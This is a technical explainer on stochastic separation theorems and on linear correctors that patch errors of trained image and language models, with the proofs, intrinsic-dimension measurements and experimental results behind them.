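2. A flat boundary at distance 0.8 from the origin, at right angles to the direction of x, cuts off a cap of the ball that contains x. This cap has at most half the volume of a ball of radius 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its share of the unit ball is at most ½ × 0.6⁵⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹².
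3. Among 10⁹ random correct cases, the expected number in the cap is at most 0.004.

The rule separates x from a billion points with a probability of about 0.996. The newer proof is simpler and gives a stronger bound. With α = 1, the chance of failure for the same billion points is less than one in a million.

Any recorded case could turn out to be an error, so an engineer may also want to know whether a rule exists for every point in a data set. For 1,000 random points in dimension 50, the 2016 argument shows that, with probability above 0.985, every point can be separated from all the others. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the first step, because each of the 1,000 points has a small chance of lying too close to the origin.

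This stronger property allows fewer points, because the number of pairs that could fail grows with the square of the number of points. Gorban and Tyukin (2017), in *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, showed that 2.7 million random points in the 100-dimensional ball are all separable from one another with probability above 99%. That estimate was very cautious, and Grechuk and colleagues obtain a limit of 1.6 × 10¹⁴ points for the same dimension and probability. They use the exact chance that the rule fails on a random pair, which is 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ in n dimensions when α = 1.

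### What happens in simulations

The theorems give guaranteed minimums. In 2016 Gorban and colleagues tested how random points behave in practice. They generated 10,000 points from a Gaussian distribution, in which each coordinate follows a bell curve, and counted how many points the rule with α = 1 separated from all 9,999 others. They repeated this 50 times per dimension, and did the same with points spread evenly through a cube. The table gives the median share of separable points, along with the theoretical minimum for a random point in a ball.

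| Dimension | Gaussian | Cube | Minimum for a ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.004% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 16% | 27% | 41% |
| 20 | 77% | 95% | 95% |
| 30 | 98% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The share of separable points rises from almost none to almost all within about 25 dimensions. It rises more slowly for the Gaussian points, and in dimension 30 the rule still failed for about 180 of the 10,000. Some of those may be separable by another linear rule, because the experiment tried only one rule per point. The Gaussian and cube results sometimes fall below the theorem's minimum in the last column, but that minimum applies only to balls.

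### The Fisher discriminant and whitening

In a ball the data spread equally in all directions. Real features have different scales, and some rise and fall together. The Fisher discriminant, which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, adjusts for both. For two groups with means μ₁ and μ₂, its coefficients are:

- w = S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)

S is the covariance matrix, a square table with each feature's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of features elsewhere. S⁻¹ is its inverse. When the first group is a single error, μ₁ is that error's feature vector. One point has no spread, so S comes from the large set of recorded cases.

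Suppose two unrelated features have mean zero and standard deviations of 10 and 1. An error at (10, 3) is one standard deviation from the mean on the first feature and three on the second. A rule that ignored these scales would use the coefficients (10, 3). The error would score 109, but a correct case at (20, 0) would score 200 and cause a false alarm. Fisher's formula divides each coefficient by the feature's variance, which gives (0.1, 3). The error now scores 10 and the correct case 2.

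Whitening makes the same adjustment to the data instead of the rule. It changes the coordinates so that the data have the same variance in every direction and no two coordinates are correlated. Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2018), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain*, describe the procedure in four steps:

1. Subtract the mean from every feature vector, and rescale each feature to a variance of 1.
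2. Find the principal components, which are the uncorrelated directions along which the data vary, ordered from the most variation to the least.
3. Delete the components with very little variation.
4. Rescale each remaining component to a variance of 1.

In the new coordinates, the mean is zero and S is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Fisher's coefficients are then the coordinates of the error, and the score is x·z, as in the proof. The third step matters because the fourth divides each component by the size of its variation, which would magnify a component with almost no variation until noise dominated the score. A common safeguard is to keep only components whose variance is at least a tenth of the largest. According to Gorban and colleagues, even a rough whitening yields useful rules.

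The engineer calculates the rule directly by computing a mean and a covariance matrix, inverting the matrix and multiplying. Other methods for finding a linear rule start from a guess and improve it, as the perceptron does, or solve an optimisation problem over all the examples, as the support vector machine does. Gorban and colleagues compare the computation required in their 2018 paper. Computing the covariance takes work proportional to the number of examples, and inverting the matrix takes at most about n³ operations, however many examples there are. For a support vector machine, the work typically grows with the square or the cube of the number of examples. Ten times as much data therefore means ten times the work for the covariance, but typically between 100 and 1,000 times the work for the support vector machine. If the engineer stores the mean and the inverted matrix, finding a rule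 for each new error takes one subtraction and one multiplication.

The best linear rule can succeed where Fisher's formula fails. Sidorov and Zolotykh (2020), in *Linear and Fisher Separability of Random Points in the d-dimensional Spherical Layer*, measured the difference on random points in a ball with a hollow core. For a single new point and a set of 10,000 others, the two kinds of rule succeeded about equally often. When every point in a set had to be separable from all the rest, the best linear rules achieved this in noticeably fewer dimensions. A corrector for one error therefore loses little by using Fisher's formula. The slower search for the best linear rule may be worthwhile for an engineer who has data of moderate dimension and expects to need many rules.

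### Adding a second rule

A single linear rule fails if even one correct case falls on the error's side of the boundary. Two rules that must both fire can still single out the error when there are several such cases. If the first rule leaves fewer than n correct cases on the error's side, a second rule can exclude all of them, except in rare arrangements such as several points on one line. This works even if the second rule's coefficients must be at right angles to the first's, which makes the two rules uncorrelated.

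Without that restriction, the claim would be trivial, because even in the plane, two lines that meet at a sharp enough angle can separate any point from the rest of a finite set. But Gorban and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that such a thin wedge is fragile. The coefficients of its two rules are nearly opposite, and a small change in either can move the boundary past the error.

Gorban and Tyukin calculated the benefit of a second rule for a random point in dimension 100, with the first boundary about 0.71 from the origin. For a set of 2.74 million correct cases, the two rules together fail with a probability below 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. For 7 × 10¹⁶ cases, by their estimate, about 31 could land beyond the first boundary, so a single rule would not be safe. The second rule can remove up to 99 such cases, and the probability that the pair fails stays below 5 × 10⁻⁹.

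However, the second rule is less reliable on new inputs. It can exclude almost any set of fewer than n points, even if they have nothing in common, so its success on the recorded cases is weak evidence that it will exclude the next correct input that passes the first rule.

### Concentration of measure

The theorems belong to a family of results about concentration of measure. In high dimensions, many quantities that could vary widely almost always stay close to one typical value. For example, 99.997% of the volume of a 100-dimensional ball lies in the outer tenth of its radius, so nearly all points chosen at random from the ball are at almost the same distance from its centre.

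Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to one another, which is the simplest intuitive reason why a linear rule can single out one of them. For random points on the surface of the unit ball in n dimensions, the position along any fixed direction has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.1 when n is 100. If that direction points towards an error x on the surface, x has position 1 and the other points cluster around 0. A threshold of 0.8 is therefore about eight standard deviations above their average position.

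Physicists encountered this effect first. A gas has so many molecules that its overall properties hardly fluctuate, and James Clerk Maxwell's formula for molecular speeds follows from the same geometry of spheres. The mathematician Paul Lévy later recognised the effect as a general property of high-dimensional space and extended it from positions along a line to any quantity that does not change too abruptly from point to point. Gorban and colleagues explain that these classical theorems show that the data lie in a thin shell, while the separation theorems describe how the points are arranged within it.

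In 1957 Richard Bellman coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality" for the difficulty of optimising over many variables, and others later applied it to data analysis. Paul Kainen described the opposite effect, a "blessing of dimensionality", in 1997. Both arise because high-dimensional space is so large that even an enormous data set leaves most of it empty. This makes the space hard to search but leaves plenty of room for a boundary that isolates a single point.

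### Who proved what

Mathematicians knew that a linear rule can usually separate each random point in a high-dimensional space from the others well before anyone used this to correct AI systems. In 1988 Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi proved it for points in an n-dimensional ball, as long as their number stays below roughly 2ⁿᐟ². David Donoho and Jared Tanner described a similar result for Gaussian points in 2009, called it surprising, and asked which other distributions share the property. These results show that a separating rule exists. The 2016 paper by Gorban and colleagues added that Fisher's formula supplies one, so engineers don't need to search for it.

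The first theorems applied only to uniform distributions in balls and ellipsoids. A year later, Gorban and Tyukin extended them to points whose coordinates are independent and bounded. The number of separable points again grows exponentially with the dimension, but the guarantee was too weak to be practical, covering at most 141 points in dimension 500. Grechuk and colleagues note that real data sets are often much larger than this and still separable.

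The 2018 paper by Gorban and colleagues gave the excluded-ball proof and an answer to Donoho and Tanner. Roughly, linear separation works for any distribution in which regions of exponentially small volume also have exponentially small probability. The paper also covered log-concave distributions, a broad class with a single peak and tails that fall at least exponentially. For this class as a whole, the guaranteed number of separable points grows only exponentially in √n. Grechuk and colleagues give an example in which much faster growth is impossible. When tails fall no faster than exponentially, one very large coordinate in y can outweigh all the others and push y's score above x's.

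Their 2020 paper replaced the unspecified constants in earlier theorems with explicit ones and gave the best possible bounds for several distributions. The results depend strongly on the shape of the data. The number of points that are all separable from one another doubles with every two extra dimensions for data distributed uniformly in a ball with α = 1, and with every four for Gaussian data. In 2021 Gorban and colleagues extended the theorems from single points to clusters, because real data often form dense clumps that violate the earlier limits on density.

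## When do real data meet the conditions of these theorems?

The excluded-ball theorem limits false alarms only under three conditions:

- The error behaves like a random draw from a distribution without dense lumps, which are small regions that hold a large share of the probability.
- The number of correctly handled cases is small compared with an exponential of the dimension.
- Future correct cases resemble the recorded ones closely enough for the same mean, scales and bounds to fit them.

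Real data can violate any of these conditions. The limit on the number of cases is the easiest to check because it depends only on the data's dimension.

### A dimension based on separability

The length of the feature vector can greatly overstate this dimension. For the pedestrian detector with 4,096 features, two standard tests gave only 13 and 45 relevant directions. Whether the theorem is useful depends on which figure is used, because with α = 0.8 and a 99% chance of success, the bound allows 4 correct cases in dimension 13 and 15 million in dimension 45.

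Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Relative intrinsic dimensionality is intrinsic to learning*, avoid counting directions. They define intrinsic dimension by how often a linear rule fails on two random inputs. The general form, from Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, is:

- n(D, δ) = −1 − log₂ P(⟨x − y, y⟩ ≥ δ)

D is the data distribution, x and y are independent draws from it, and the angle brackets mean the dot product. The point to single out is y. When δ = 0, the inequality becomes x·y ≥ y·y, which holds exactly when the rule with α = 1 fails.

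For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, the formula gives exactly d. The excluded ball for a given x takes up ‖x‖ᵈ/2ᵈ of the unit ball. The average of ‖x‖ᵈ is 1/2, so the failure probability is 1/2ᵈ⁺¹, the value used in the optimal bounds.

Suppose one random pair in 1,000 fails in a real data set. The base-2 logarithm of 1/1,000 is about −10, so the intrinsic dimension is about 9, whether the feature vector has 50 numbers or 5,000. A gate built from one random input would open on about one in 1,000 of the others. If the error it was built for recurs only once in 100,000 inputs, the gate will probably do more harm than good.

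Grechuk and colleagues show that, for independent draws from any distribution, this failure rate determines the expected number of failures. If a random pair fails with probability f, the expected number among M points is exactly M(M − 1)f, counting each pair in both directions, so a better proof can't improve on it. The table shows how many points keep the expected number of failures below 0.01.

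| Intrinsic dimension | Correct cases, for one error | Points, if each must be separable from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 3 |
| 20 | 20,971 | 145 |
| 30 | 21 million | 4,634 |

Measuring a high intrinsic dimension takes a lot of data. A sample of 20,000 inputs contains 400 million ordered pairs, and a single failing pair brings the estimate down to 27.6. Sutton and colleagues list accurate estimation from samples as an open problem.

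### Measurements on faces and language models

In their 2018 paper, Gorban and colleagues tested separability on 13,233 photographs of 5,749 famous people. The FaceNet network turned each photograph into 128 numbers, placing similar faces close together. The researchers kept 57 principal components, whitened them, and scaled every vector to length 1. They then compared how often separation failed for the faces and for points spread evenly over a sphere. The faces' failure rate matched that of a sphere in about 16 dimensions at α = 0.8 and 14 at α = 0.9. When the researchers counted only failures between photographs of different people, these figures rose to 27 and 19.

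Without the scaling to length 1, at α = 0.8, 4,058 of the photographs (31%) were inseparable from at least one other photograph, but only 55 (0.4%) were inseparable from a photograph of somebody else. Almost all the failures were therefore between photographs of the same person. FaceNet is trained to group these together, so a gate built from one misread photograph will tend to open on others of that person. This helps if the base model misreads those too, and causes false alarms if it doesn't.

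The failures were also concentrated. The reported average implies about 16,000 failing pairs, which would have affected about 70% of the photographs if they had been scattered at random. The average failure rate can therefore exaggerate how many points are inseparable when data are clumped. A few failures persisted even at α = 0.99, and the researchers traced them to two pairs of identical images with different names. Identical images have identical feature vectors, so no rule that uses only those vectors can separate them.

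For language models, Sutton and colleagues' 2024 paper estimated intrinsic dimension from 20,000 Wikipedia passages. It was far below the number of entries in the feature vector, and it was low in early layers and highest about halfway through the model. In layer 18 of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it was 16.7 after the researchers subtracted the mean and scaled each vector to length 1. In the feature space of GRACE, an earlier method for editing models, it was 13.9 at the same layer. The other values in this table follow from the paper's guaranteed limits on false alarms.

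| Model and layer | Length of feature vector | Wikipedia text | Short factual statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, layer 18 | 4,096 | 17 | 16 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 17 | 4,096 | 20 | 17 |
| Mamba 1.4B, layer 33 | 2,048 | 21 | 14 |

Intrinsic dimension therefore depends on the inputs as much as on the model. An engineer who measures it on general text may overestimate it for the narrower range of requests a deployed system receives.

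These values also overstate the models' intrinsic dimension. Vectors of length 1 all lie on a sphere, where no two distinct points fail at δ = 0, so the researchers used a δ of about −0.02. A pair then fails when the cosine of the angle between the vectors is at least 0.98. By this measure, points spread evenly over a sphere in nine dimensions would have an intrinsic dimension of about 20. The table above on the number of separable points depends only on the failure rate, so it still applies to the models, provided the rule uses an equally strict threshold.

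Intrinsic dimension values from other definitions are not interchangeable with values from Sutton and colleagues' definition. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025) uses the more common definition, the smallest number of degrees of freedom needed to describe the data locally. A circle has dimension 1 under that definition but infinite dimension at δ = 0 under Sutton and colleagues', because a straight line can separate any point on a circle from all the others.

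Adding derived features to lengthen the vector does not reliably fix low intrinsic dimension. In their 2023 paper, Sutton and colleagues took points from a ball and added products of their coordinates as features. As the degree of the products rose, the number of features kept growing, but the intrinsic dimension peaked and then fell.

### Dense lumps and the distributions that qualify

A simple example shows why the theorem does not apply to clumped data. Suppose all inputs fall into 100 equally common clumps that are far apart, and the points in each clump are nearly identical. Two random inputs share a clump 1% of the time. The rule with α = 1 fails for half of those pairs, because either point is equally likely to lie farther out, so one pair in 200 fails overall. That makes the intrinsic dimension log₂ 100, or about 6.6, however many dimensions the space has. If an error lands in a clump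 with 1,000 correct cases, a gate with α = 0.8 also opens on all of them.

Gorban and colleagues' 2018 paper and Grechuk and colleagues between them cover several classes of distribution without such lumps:

- **Smeared absolutely continuous distributions.** Under ordinary absolute continuity, a region with no volume has no probability. The "smeared" version requires constants A, B and C, with B below 1, such that any convex region with at most Aⁿ of the ball's volume has a probability of at most C × Bⁿ. A linear rule then exists for every point with high probability, although Fisher's formula may not find it. The guaranteed number of points grows by at most 5% per dimension, so it cannot exceed 131 in dimension 100.
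- **Product distributions.** These have the independent, bounded coordinates of the 2017 theorem, and each coordinate must also vary by at least some fixed amount. Real features are rarely independent.
- **Log-concave distributions.** Growth that is exponential in the dimension itself, and not just in its square root, is guaranteed when the logarithm of the density curves downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least γ. With γ = 1, the value for a standard Gaussian, Grechuk and colleagues guarantee 7,974 points in dimension 100 and 1.8 billion in dimension 200. With γ = 0.6, the guarantees are 61 and 92,783.

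Grechuk and colleagues also prove a theorem for mixtures of distributions with this minimum curvature, and consider it general enough for most practical purposes. A mixture can have several peaks, so it can describe data with a few broad groups.

An engineer cannot confirm from a sample that data belong to one of these classes. In a hundred dimensions, almost every small region contains no recorded points, so its probability is unknown. The classes explain why separation is common, but the measured failure rate is better evidence about a particular model.

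### Counting clusters instead of points

In their 2021 theorems for clustered data, Gorban and colleagues treat each cluster as a solid body, which they call a granule, and ignore how the points are arranged inside it.

In the simplest version, every cluster fits inside a ball of radius R. A rule built from the centre x of an error cluster must open on that whole cluster and stay closed on every other one. For each other cluster, the positions of x at which this could fail lie in an excluded ball, as before, but its radius is now at most:

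- ξ = 1/(2α) + R(1 + 1/α)

The rest of the proof works the same way with clusters in place of points. With the same limit on the density of x, but with r between ξ and 1, the chance of success is at least 99% for up to 0.01 × (r/ξ)ⁿ/C clusters. For α = 0.9, r = 0.9, C = 1 and R = 0.1, that is 30 clusters in dimension 50, about 92,600 in dimension 100 and 860 billion in dimension 200. Each cluster can contain any number of points but must be compact. With the same α, r and C, the guarantee disappears once R reaches about 0.16.

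Because the gate in this version opens on a whole cluster, the corrector can also catch errors in that cluster that the engineer has never seen.

Real clusters may be long in some directions and thin in others. The 2021 paper extends the result to ellipsoids, provided their axis lengths shrink quickly enough from longest to shortest. The position of each error cluster must also remain uncertain once its orientation is known. If a cluster's longest axis points towards the origin and reaches it, no rule of this kind can separate the cluster even from the origin.

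None of this helps when errors and correct cases share a cluster. The 2018 paper then recommends finding the clusters first, assigning each new input to one of them, and building a separate rule inside each cluster with its own centre, so that only variation within the cluster matters. The paper analyses a worst case in which the cluster centres are arbitrary and each point lies at a random position within a distance ε of its centre. Grechuk and colleagues calculated the guarantee for 100,000 points in a ball of radius 1. With ε = 0.5, there is no guarantee in dimension 500 but a 99.98% chance of success in dimension 1,000. With ε = 0.1, even dimension 10,000 is not enough for a guarantee, and dimension 20,000 gives a 96% chance.

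### Errors that resemble correct cases

The most serious objection is that networks often make mistakes on inputs that resemble ones they handle correctly. A lamp post that a detector labels as a pedestrian probably has features much like a pedestrian's. Such an error is hardly a random point, so the theorem may not apply to it.

Suppose that 1% of a model's inputs are errors. The probability that an error falls in some region is then at most 100 times the probability that an input falls there. If the density of the inputs as a whole satisfies the theorem's condition, so does the density of the errors, with C at most 100 times larger. At α = 0.8, ten extra dimensions offset that factor. The 2018 paper has a more general comparison theorem based on the same principle. If data from one distribution are separable, so are data from any other distribution whose probabilities are at most a constant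 multiple of the first's.

The guarantee can therefore hold even when errors lie near correct cases, as long as the data as a whole have no dense clusters. The measurements on faces and language models make that assumption doubtful. The argument also fails for an input that an attacker designs to resemble a correct case, because such an input is not drawn at random from the normal inputs.

If an individual error and a correct case both have length 1, a gate for the error with α = 0.8 also opens on the correct case when the distance between them is below 0.63. Raising α to 0.99 reduces this distance to 0.14, but the gate then opens only on the closest variants of the error. An engineer can check the recorded cases directly, and may be able to choose another layer where the error is farther from the correct cases.

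Whether a gate catches *other* errors depends on two distributions. Sutton and colleagues' 2023 paper illustrates this with two groups of points, each spread evenly through a ball of radius 1. The best linear boundary lies halfway between the centres. In dimension 100, it classifies about 54% of points correctly when the centres are 0.02 apart, 84% when they are 0.2 apart and 99.9% when they are 0.6 apart. In one dimension, it classifies every point correctly once the centres are 2 apart. A higher dimension reduces the distance needed for a given accuracy, but the centres must still be some distance apart.

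To measure this, the paper defines a relative intrinsic dimension, n(E, K). The formula is the one above with δ = 0, except that y is a random error from E, x is a random correct case from K, and the engineer can choose the origin. For a gate built from one error, with its boundary passing through that error:

- the chance of a false alarm on a random correct case is 1/2^(n(E, K) + 1)
- the chance of catching another random error is 1/2^(n(E) + 1)

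where n(E) is the intrinsic dimension of the errors alone, measured from the same origin. If n(E, K) is 15 and n(E) is 1, the gate catches a quarter of new errors and opens on one correct case in 65,536. If both are 15, the gate is equally unlikely to open on a new error. A useful corrector therefore needs errors that resemble one another but differ from the correct cases.

Sutton and colleagues prove that when the engineer averages the rules from k errors, a random correct case leaves the gate closed with a probability of at least (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the false-alarm rate for a single error. With ten errors and p = 1/65,536, this probability is at least 99.98%. Their bounds on the probability of catching new errors are too loose to be informative unless k is small or the intrinsic dimension is very high or very low.

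### When the inputs change

The researchers credit Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, with pointing out that real data streams are far from being independent samples of one fixed distribution. This alone does not invalidate the 2018 theorem, which assumes nothing about how the correct cases are arranged inside the ball.

A corrector uses a mean and a covariance matrix that the engineer computed from past data. For points on a sphere in dimension 100, a threshold of 0.8 was about eight standard deviations above the average score of a correct case. If the correct cases later shift by 0.5 towards the error, the gap falls to three standard deviations, and the gate opens on roughly one correct case in 1,000. A shift of the same size in a random direction would do little damage because it would be almost at right angles to the error.

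Shifts in practice may not be random in this sense. Suppose that a pedestrian detector is used mainly by day and the engineer builds a gate from a mistake it made at night. If the operator later extends the service to night driving, correct cases will move towards that mistake, because more of them will be dark too.

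## How are correctors built, and what have they fixed in image systems?

A deployed model usually makes several kinds of mistake, and one linear rule rarely covers them all. In 2021 Gorban and colleagues proposed a multi-corrector, a set of elementary correctors controlled by a dispatcher. The dispatcher compares each new input with groups of earlier cases and passes it to the corrector for the most similar group. Researchers have tested this design and simpler ones on pedestrian detection, object recognition and facial emotion recognition. Since 2025, related designs have corrected errors on food photographs, medical images and pictures of crowds.

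### Building a multi-corrector

The engineer starts with two sets of recorded cases, one of errors and one of inputs that the base model handled correctly. The gate takes seven steps to build:

1. Collect a feature vector for each case. It can combine numbers from several layers.
2. Calculate the mean of the errors and subtract it from every vector in both sets.
3. Find the principal components of the errors and keep only the leading ones.
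4. Whiten the data, by rescaling each component so that the errors have a variance of 1 along it.
5. Divide the correct cases into clusters. The usual method is k-means, which places a chosen number of centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats.
6. Calculate one Fisher discriminant per cluster, separating that cluster from the errors.
7. Choose a threshold for each rule, or a single threshold for all of them.

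For a new input, the program repeats the same centring, projection and rescaling, finds the nearest cluster centre, and applies only that cluster's rule. The gate opens only if the score is below the threshold, because a score above it means that the input resembles the correct cases. The single-error gates described earlier open on high scores instead.

After step 4 the errors have mean zero and the identity matrix I as their covariance, which simplifies Fisher's formula. For a cluster with centre m and covariance matrix S, the coefficients are:

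- w = (I + S)⁻¹m, rescaled to length 1

Suppose there is one cluster, with its centre at (4, 1) and variances of 3 and 1 along two uncorrelated components. The formula divides 4 by 1 + 3 and 1 by 1 + 1, which gives (1, 0.5), or about (0.89, 0.45) after rescaling. The errors' scores then average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the correct cases' scores average 4.0 with a standard deviation of 1.6. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the threshold has these effects:

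| Threshold | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 3% |
| 2 | 98% | 10% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 26% |

The multi-corrector, as generally described, groups errors into clusters. Each elementary corrector handles one kind of mistake with its own replacement rule, and the dispatcher updates the clusters when new errors arrive. The version that Gorban and colleagues tested instead clusters the correct cases and treats the errors as a single group. An unfamiliar input can therefore trigger a corrector because it resembles none of the recorded clusters of correct cases, even if the base model would have handled it well.

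### Removing false detections

The first experiments, in 2016, used single linear rules. Gorban and colleagues trained VGG-11, an image network with 11 layers of weights, on 114,000 pictures of pedestrians and 375,000 other pictures. A program slid a window across each video frame at several scales, and the network labelled each patch. The network classified every training image correctly, but in new images it still detected pedestrians where there were none.

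Whitening was important because without it, a rule built from one false detection also rejected, on average, about 2.1% of the 114,000 pedestrian images, or some 2,400. The researchers then built Fisher rules on the leading 50 principal components, one for each of 25 false detections. Each rule isolated its own error without rejecting any pedestrian images, and the result was the same with 2,000 components.

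Covering 25 errors with one rule was harder. The rule failed with 50 components but succeeded consistently with more than 87. It is harder because the rule points at the average of the errors. If 25 error vectors have length 1 and are all at right angles to one another, each scores only 0.2 in that direction, so the boundary has to move from a distance of 1, for a single error, to within 0.2 of the origin. More components help because the scores of unrelated correct cases then cluster more tightly around zero. The researchers tested this rule on the same errors and pedestrian images they had used to build it, so the result shows that one rule can separate the two groups, but not that it would catch new errors.

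They also tested rules on video, this time using support vector machines:

| Video | Frames | False detections | True detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 288 | 31 → 0 | 490 → 489 |
| ETH | 1,208 | 9 → 0 | 4,288 → 4,170 |

The researchers trained a new corrector for each video, so the zeros measure how well a rule can fit known errors. The true detections are probably a fairer test because, at least for a third video, the correct examples used in training came from the network's original training images, not from the video.

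On the ETH video, the corrector removed 9 false detections but also 118 true ones, which was 2.8% of the true detections. Because 99.8% of the detector's detections were already correct, even a corrector that removed every false one would have had to remove fewer than 0.21% of the true ones to produce a net improvement. Removing a true detection is also a worse mistake than keeping a false one, because the system then no longer reports a pedestrian who is there.

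A corrector that can only remove detections cannot recover people the detector missed. Modern detectors compute many more candidate boxes than they report, and some of the discarded boxes contain people. In *Choosing Supervised Post-Processing for Frozen Person Detectors*, Zhou and Jia (2026) trained a module that gives every candidate a new score. The module uses 100 numbers per box, including the class probabilities, the box's position and shape, and its agreement with the boxes the detector would normally report. It has no gate, so it is always on.

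The test set was 319 pictures of crowds containing 7,246 people. The detector found 5,684 people with its normal settings and 5,848 with the best conventional method of selecting boxes. The module found 6,004, with slightly fewer boxes that matched nobody. It found 300 people that the conventional method missed and lost 144 that the method had found, a net gain of 156. Another trained module found 6,002 people, but each of the two modules found more than 150 that the other missed.

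Which inputs the module received mattered more than how many. In a separate test on 320 pictures, a module that used only the scores for "person" and "background" found 5,767 people. Adding the other 89 class scores reduced this to 5,708. When the module already had the class scores and the box's shape, adding three numbers about the boxes the detector reported raised the total from 5,719 to 5,994, but also added 96 unmatched boxes.

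Zhou and Jia then applied the module to two other datasets without retraining it or changing its threshold, which is a stricter test than building a new corrector for each video. In 223 frames of street video, the module found 3,030 people, compared with 2,988 for the conventional method, and produced 221 fewer unmatched boxes. It brought no improvement in the main test on the other dataset.

### Tight and loose gates

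Widening a gate to catch errors similar to the recorded ones also risks more false alarms. The pedestrian study compared two ways of drawing the gate's boundary, using a video of Nottingham streets with 189 false and 2,896 true detections.

The support vector machine removed 13 false detections without losing a true one, and its losses of true detections grew slowly as the researchers trained it on more errors. The Fisher rules removed many more false detections than they were built from, but they lost true detections faster as the number of training errors grew. This is probably because the researchers had tuned the support vector machine to separate every training example, so it could follow the recorded errors closely, while Fisher's formula uses only means and covariances, which describe a general direction. Gorban and colleagues consider Fisher rules better for correcting a few errors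 and support vector machines better for correcting many.

Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Construction of Correcting Ensembles for Legacy Artificial Intelligence Systems*, derive the price of a looser threshold. In one of their examples, every coordinate is independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. A gate built from one error opens when an input's score exceeds a fraction t of the typical squared length of a vector. For M correct cases in dimension n:

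- chance of any false alarm ≤ M × exp(−nt²/18)

With 10,000 correct cases in dimension 500, this limit is 0.02% for t = 0.8, 1.2% for t = 0.7 and 45% for t = 0.6. The guarantee weakens quickly as a lower t widens the gate, although the paper's simulations show that these upper limits can be far above the actual values.

The same paper proves that one rule can cover several errors more safely if they resemble one another. In the example with 25 errors of length 1, the boundary had to come within 0.2 of the origin because the errors were unrelated. If every pair had a dot product of 0.5, the boundary could stay 0.72 away. Gorban and colleagues therefore recommend clustering errors before correcting them.

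*Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* provides measurements of a strict and a loose gate on the same base models. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, used ResNet-50 networks to classify pets, skin lesions and prostate tissue. The strict gate consists of gradient-boosted decision trees, a series of small yes-or-no trees in which each new one reduces the remaining error of those before it. The loose gate flags any answer whose top probability falls below an average level. The shares of errors caught in this table follow from the paper's precision and F1 scores:

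| Images | Strict: flags that were right | Strict: errors caught | Loose: flags that were right | Loose: errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 62% | 28% | 51% | 76% |
| Skin lesions | 67% | 39% | 45% | 72% |
| Prostate tissue | 49% | 10% | 48% | 54% |

On prostate tissue, the strict gate missed most of the errors and barely improved precision. On the other two tasks, it also missed some errors, but precision improved meaningfully.

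The full corrector uses the strict gate and adds another classifier, which judges whether a suspected error is severe. An error is severe if the network confuses a cat with a dog, or benign tissue with malignant. The corrector replaces the answer only if this classifier judges the error severe, and it chooses the most probable class from the opposite group, such as a dog class instead of a cat class. Severe errors fell from 1,843 to 1,702 for pets, from 220 to 145 for skin lesions and from 191 to 167 for prostate tissue.

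For skin lesions, all of the improvement came from fewer false cancer warnings. The corrected system labelled 75 benign lesions as malignant, down from 153, but 70 malignant lesions as benign, up from 67. For prostate tissue, correction reduced missed cancers from 136 to 115.

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates also trained a ResNet-50 directly to separate benign from malignant lesions. It classified 89.4% of the 1,512 test images correctly, compared with 90.4% for the corrected system. That difference of about 15 images is too small to show that correction is better than training a network for the task.

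### What a 70% gate means in practice

The 2021 multi-corrector experiments used CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Gorban and colleagues trained a network on nine of the classes, and it labelled 73% of new images correctly. For each image, they took a feature vector of 393 numbers from four layers of the network. They built a multi-corrector from the training images the network had labelled correctly and incorrectly, using 20 principal components and 10 clusters.

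The gate predicted errors on new images with a sensitivity and specificity of about 70% each. It flagged about 70% of the wrong answers and left about 70% of the correct ones alone. How useful that is depends on the base rate, the share of all answers that are wrong. With 9,000 test images and 27% errors, the numbers are roughly:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 1,701 | 729 | 2,430 |
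| Correct answer | 1,971 | 4,599 | 6,570 |
| Total | 3,672 | 5,328 | 9,000 |

Only 1,701 of the 3,672 flags (46%) mark actual errors. The gate flags 70% of errors and 30% of correct answers, but there are so many more correct answers that they make up most of the flags. If the base model made errors on only 1% of inputs, about 2% of the same gate's flags would mark actual errors.

A corrector that always changed a flagged label would lower accuracy, even if it found the right label for every flagged error, because it would also replace all 1,971 correct labels it flagged with wrong ones. Abstaining works better. If the system passed the flagged images to a person, its accuracy on the rest would be 86%, but the person would have to check 41% of all images.

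Gorban and colleagues point out that in dimension 20 the excluded-ball theorem covers only about 120 correct cases, yet the multi-corrector worked with tens of thousands. They suggest that the data's cluster structure may explain this. However, the theorem concerns gates that raise no false alarms, while the multi-corrector's gate opened on about 30% of correct cases. The multi-corrector's moderate success therefore doesn't show that linear rules separate individual errors in these data, whether or not the data are clustered.

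### Adding a missing class

Gorban and colleagues also used the multi-corrector to add trucks, the class they had left out of the network's training. They treated the 5,000 training images of trucks as the errors and the other 45,000 as the correct cases. When the gate opens, the replacement rule outputs "truck".

Building this corrector took 1.32 seconds on the same laptop that had taken about 10.5 hours to train the network. The comparison is somewhat unequal, because the corrector depends on features the network learned during that long training, and developers can teach a network an extra class without retraining it from scratch. The researchers say they don't regard correctors as a replacement for deeper retraining. The experiment also used all the original training images, so it saved computation but still needed old data, and that need is one of the main objections to retraining.

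With 20 components, performance stopped improving at about 10 clusters. With 100 components, a single cluster did almost as well as several. With 100 components and 300 clusters, the corrector overfitted, doing better on its training images than on new ones, but it still roughly matched the 10-cluster version on new images.

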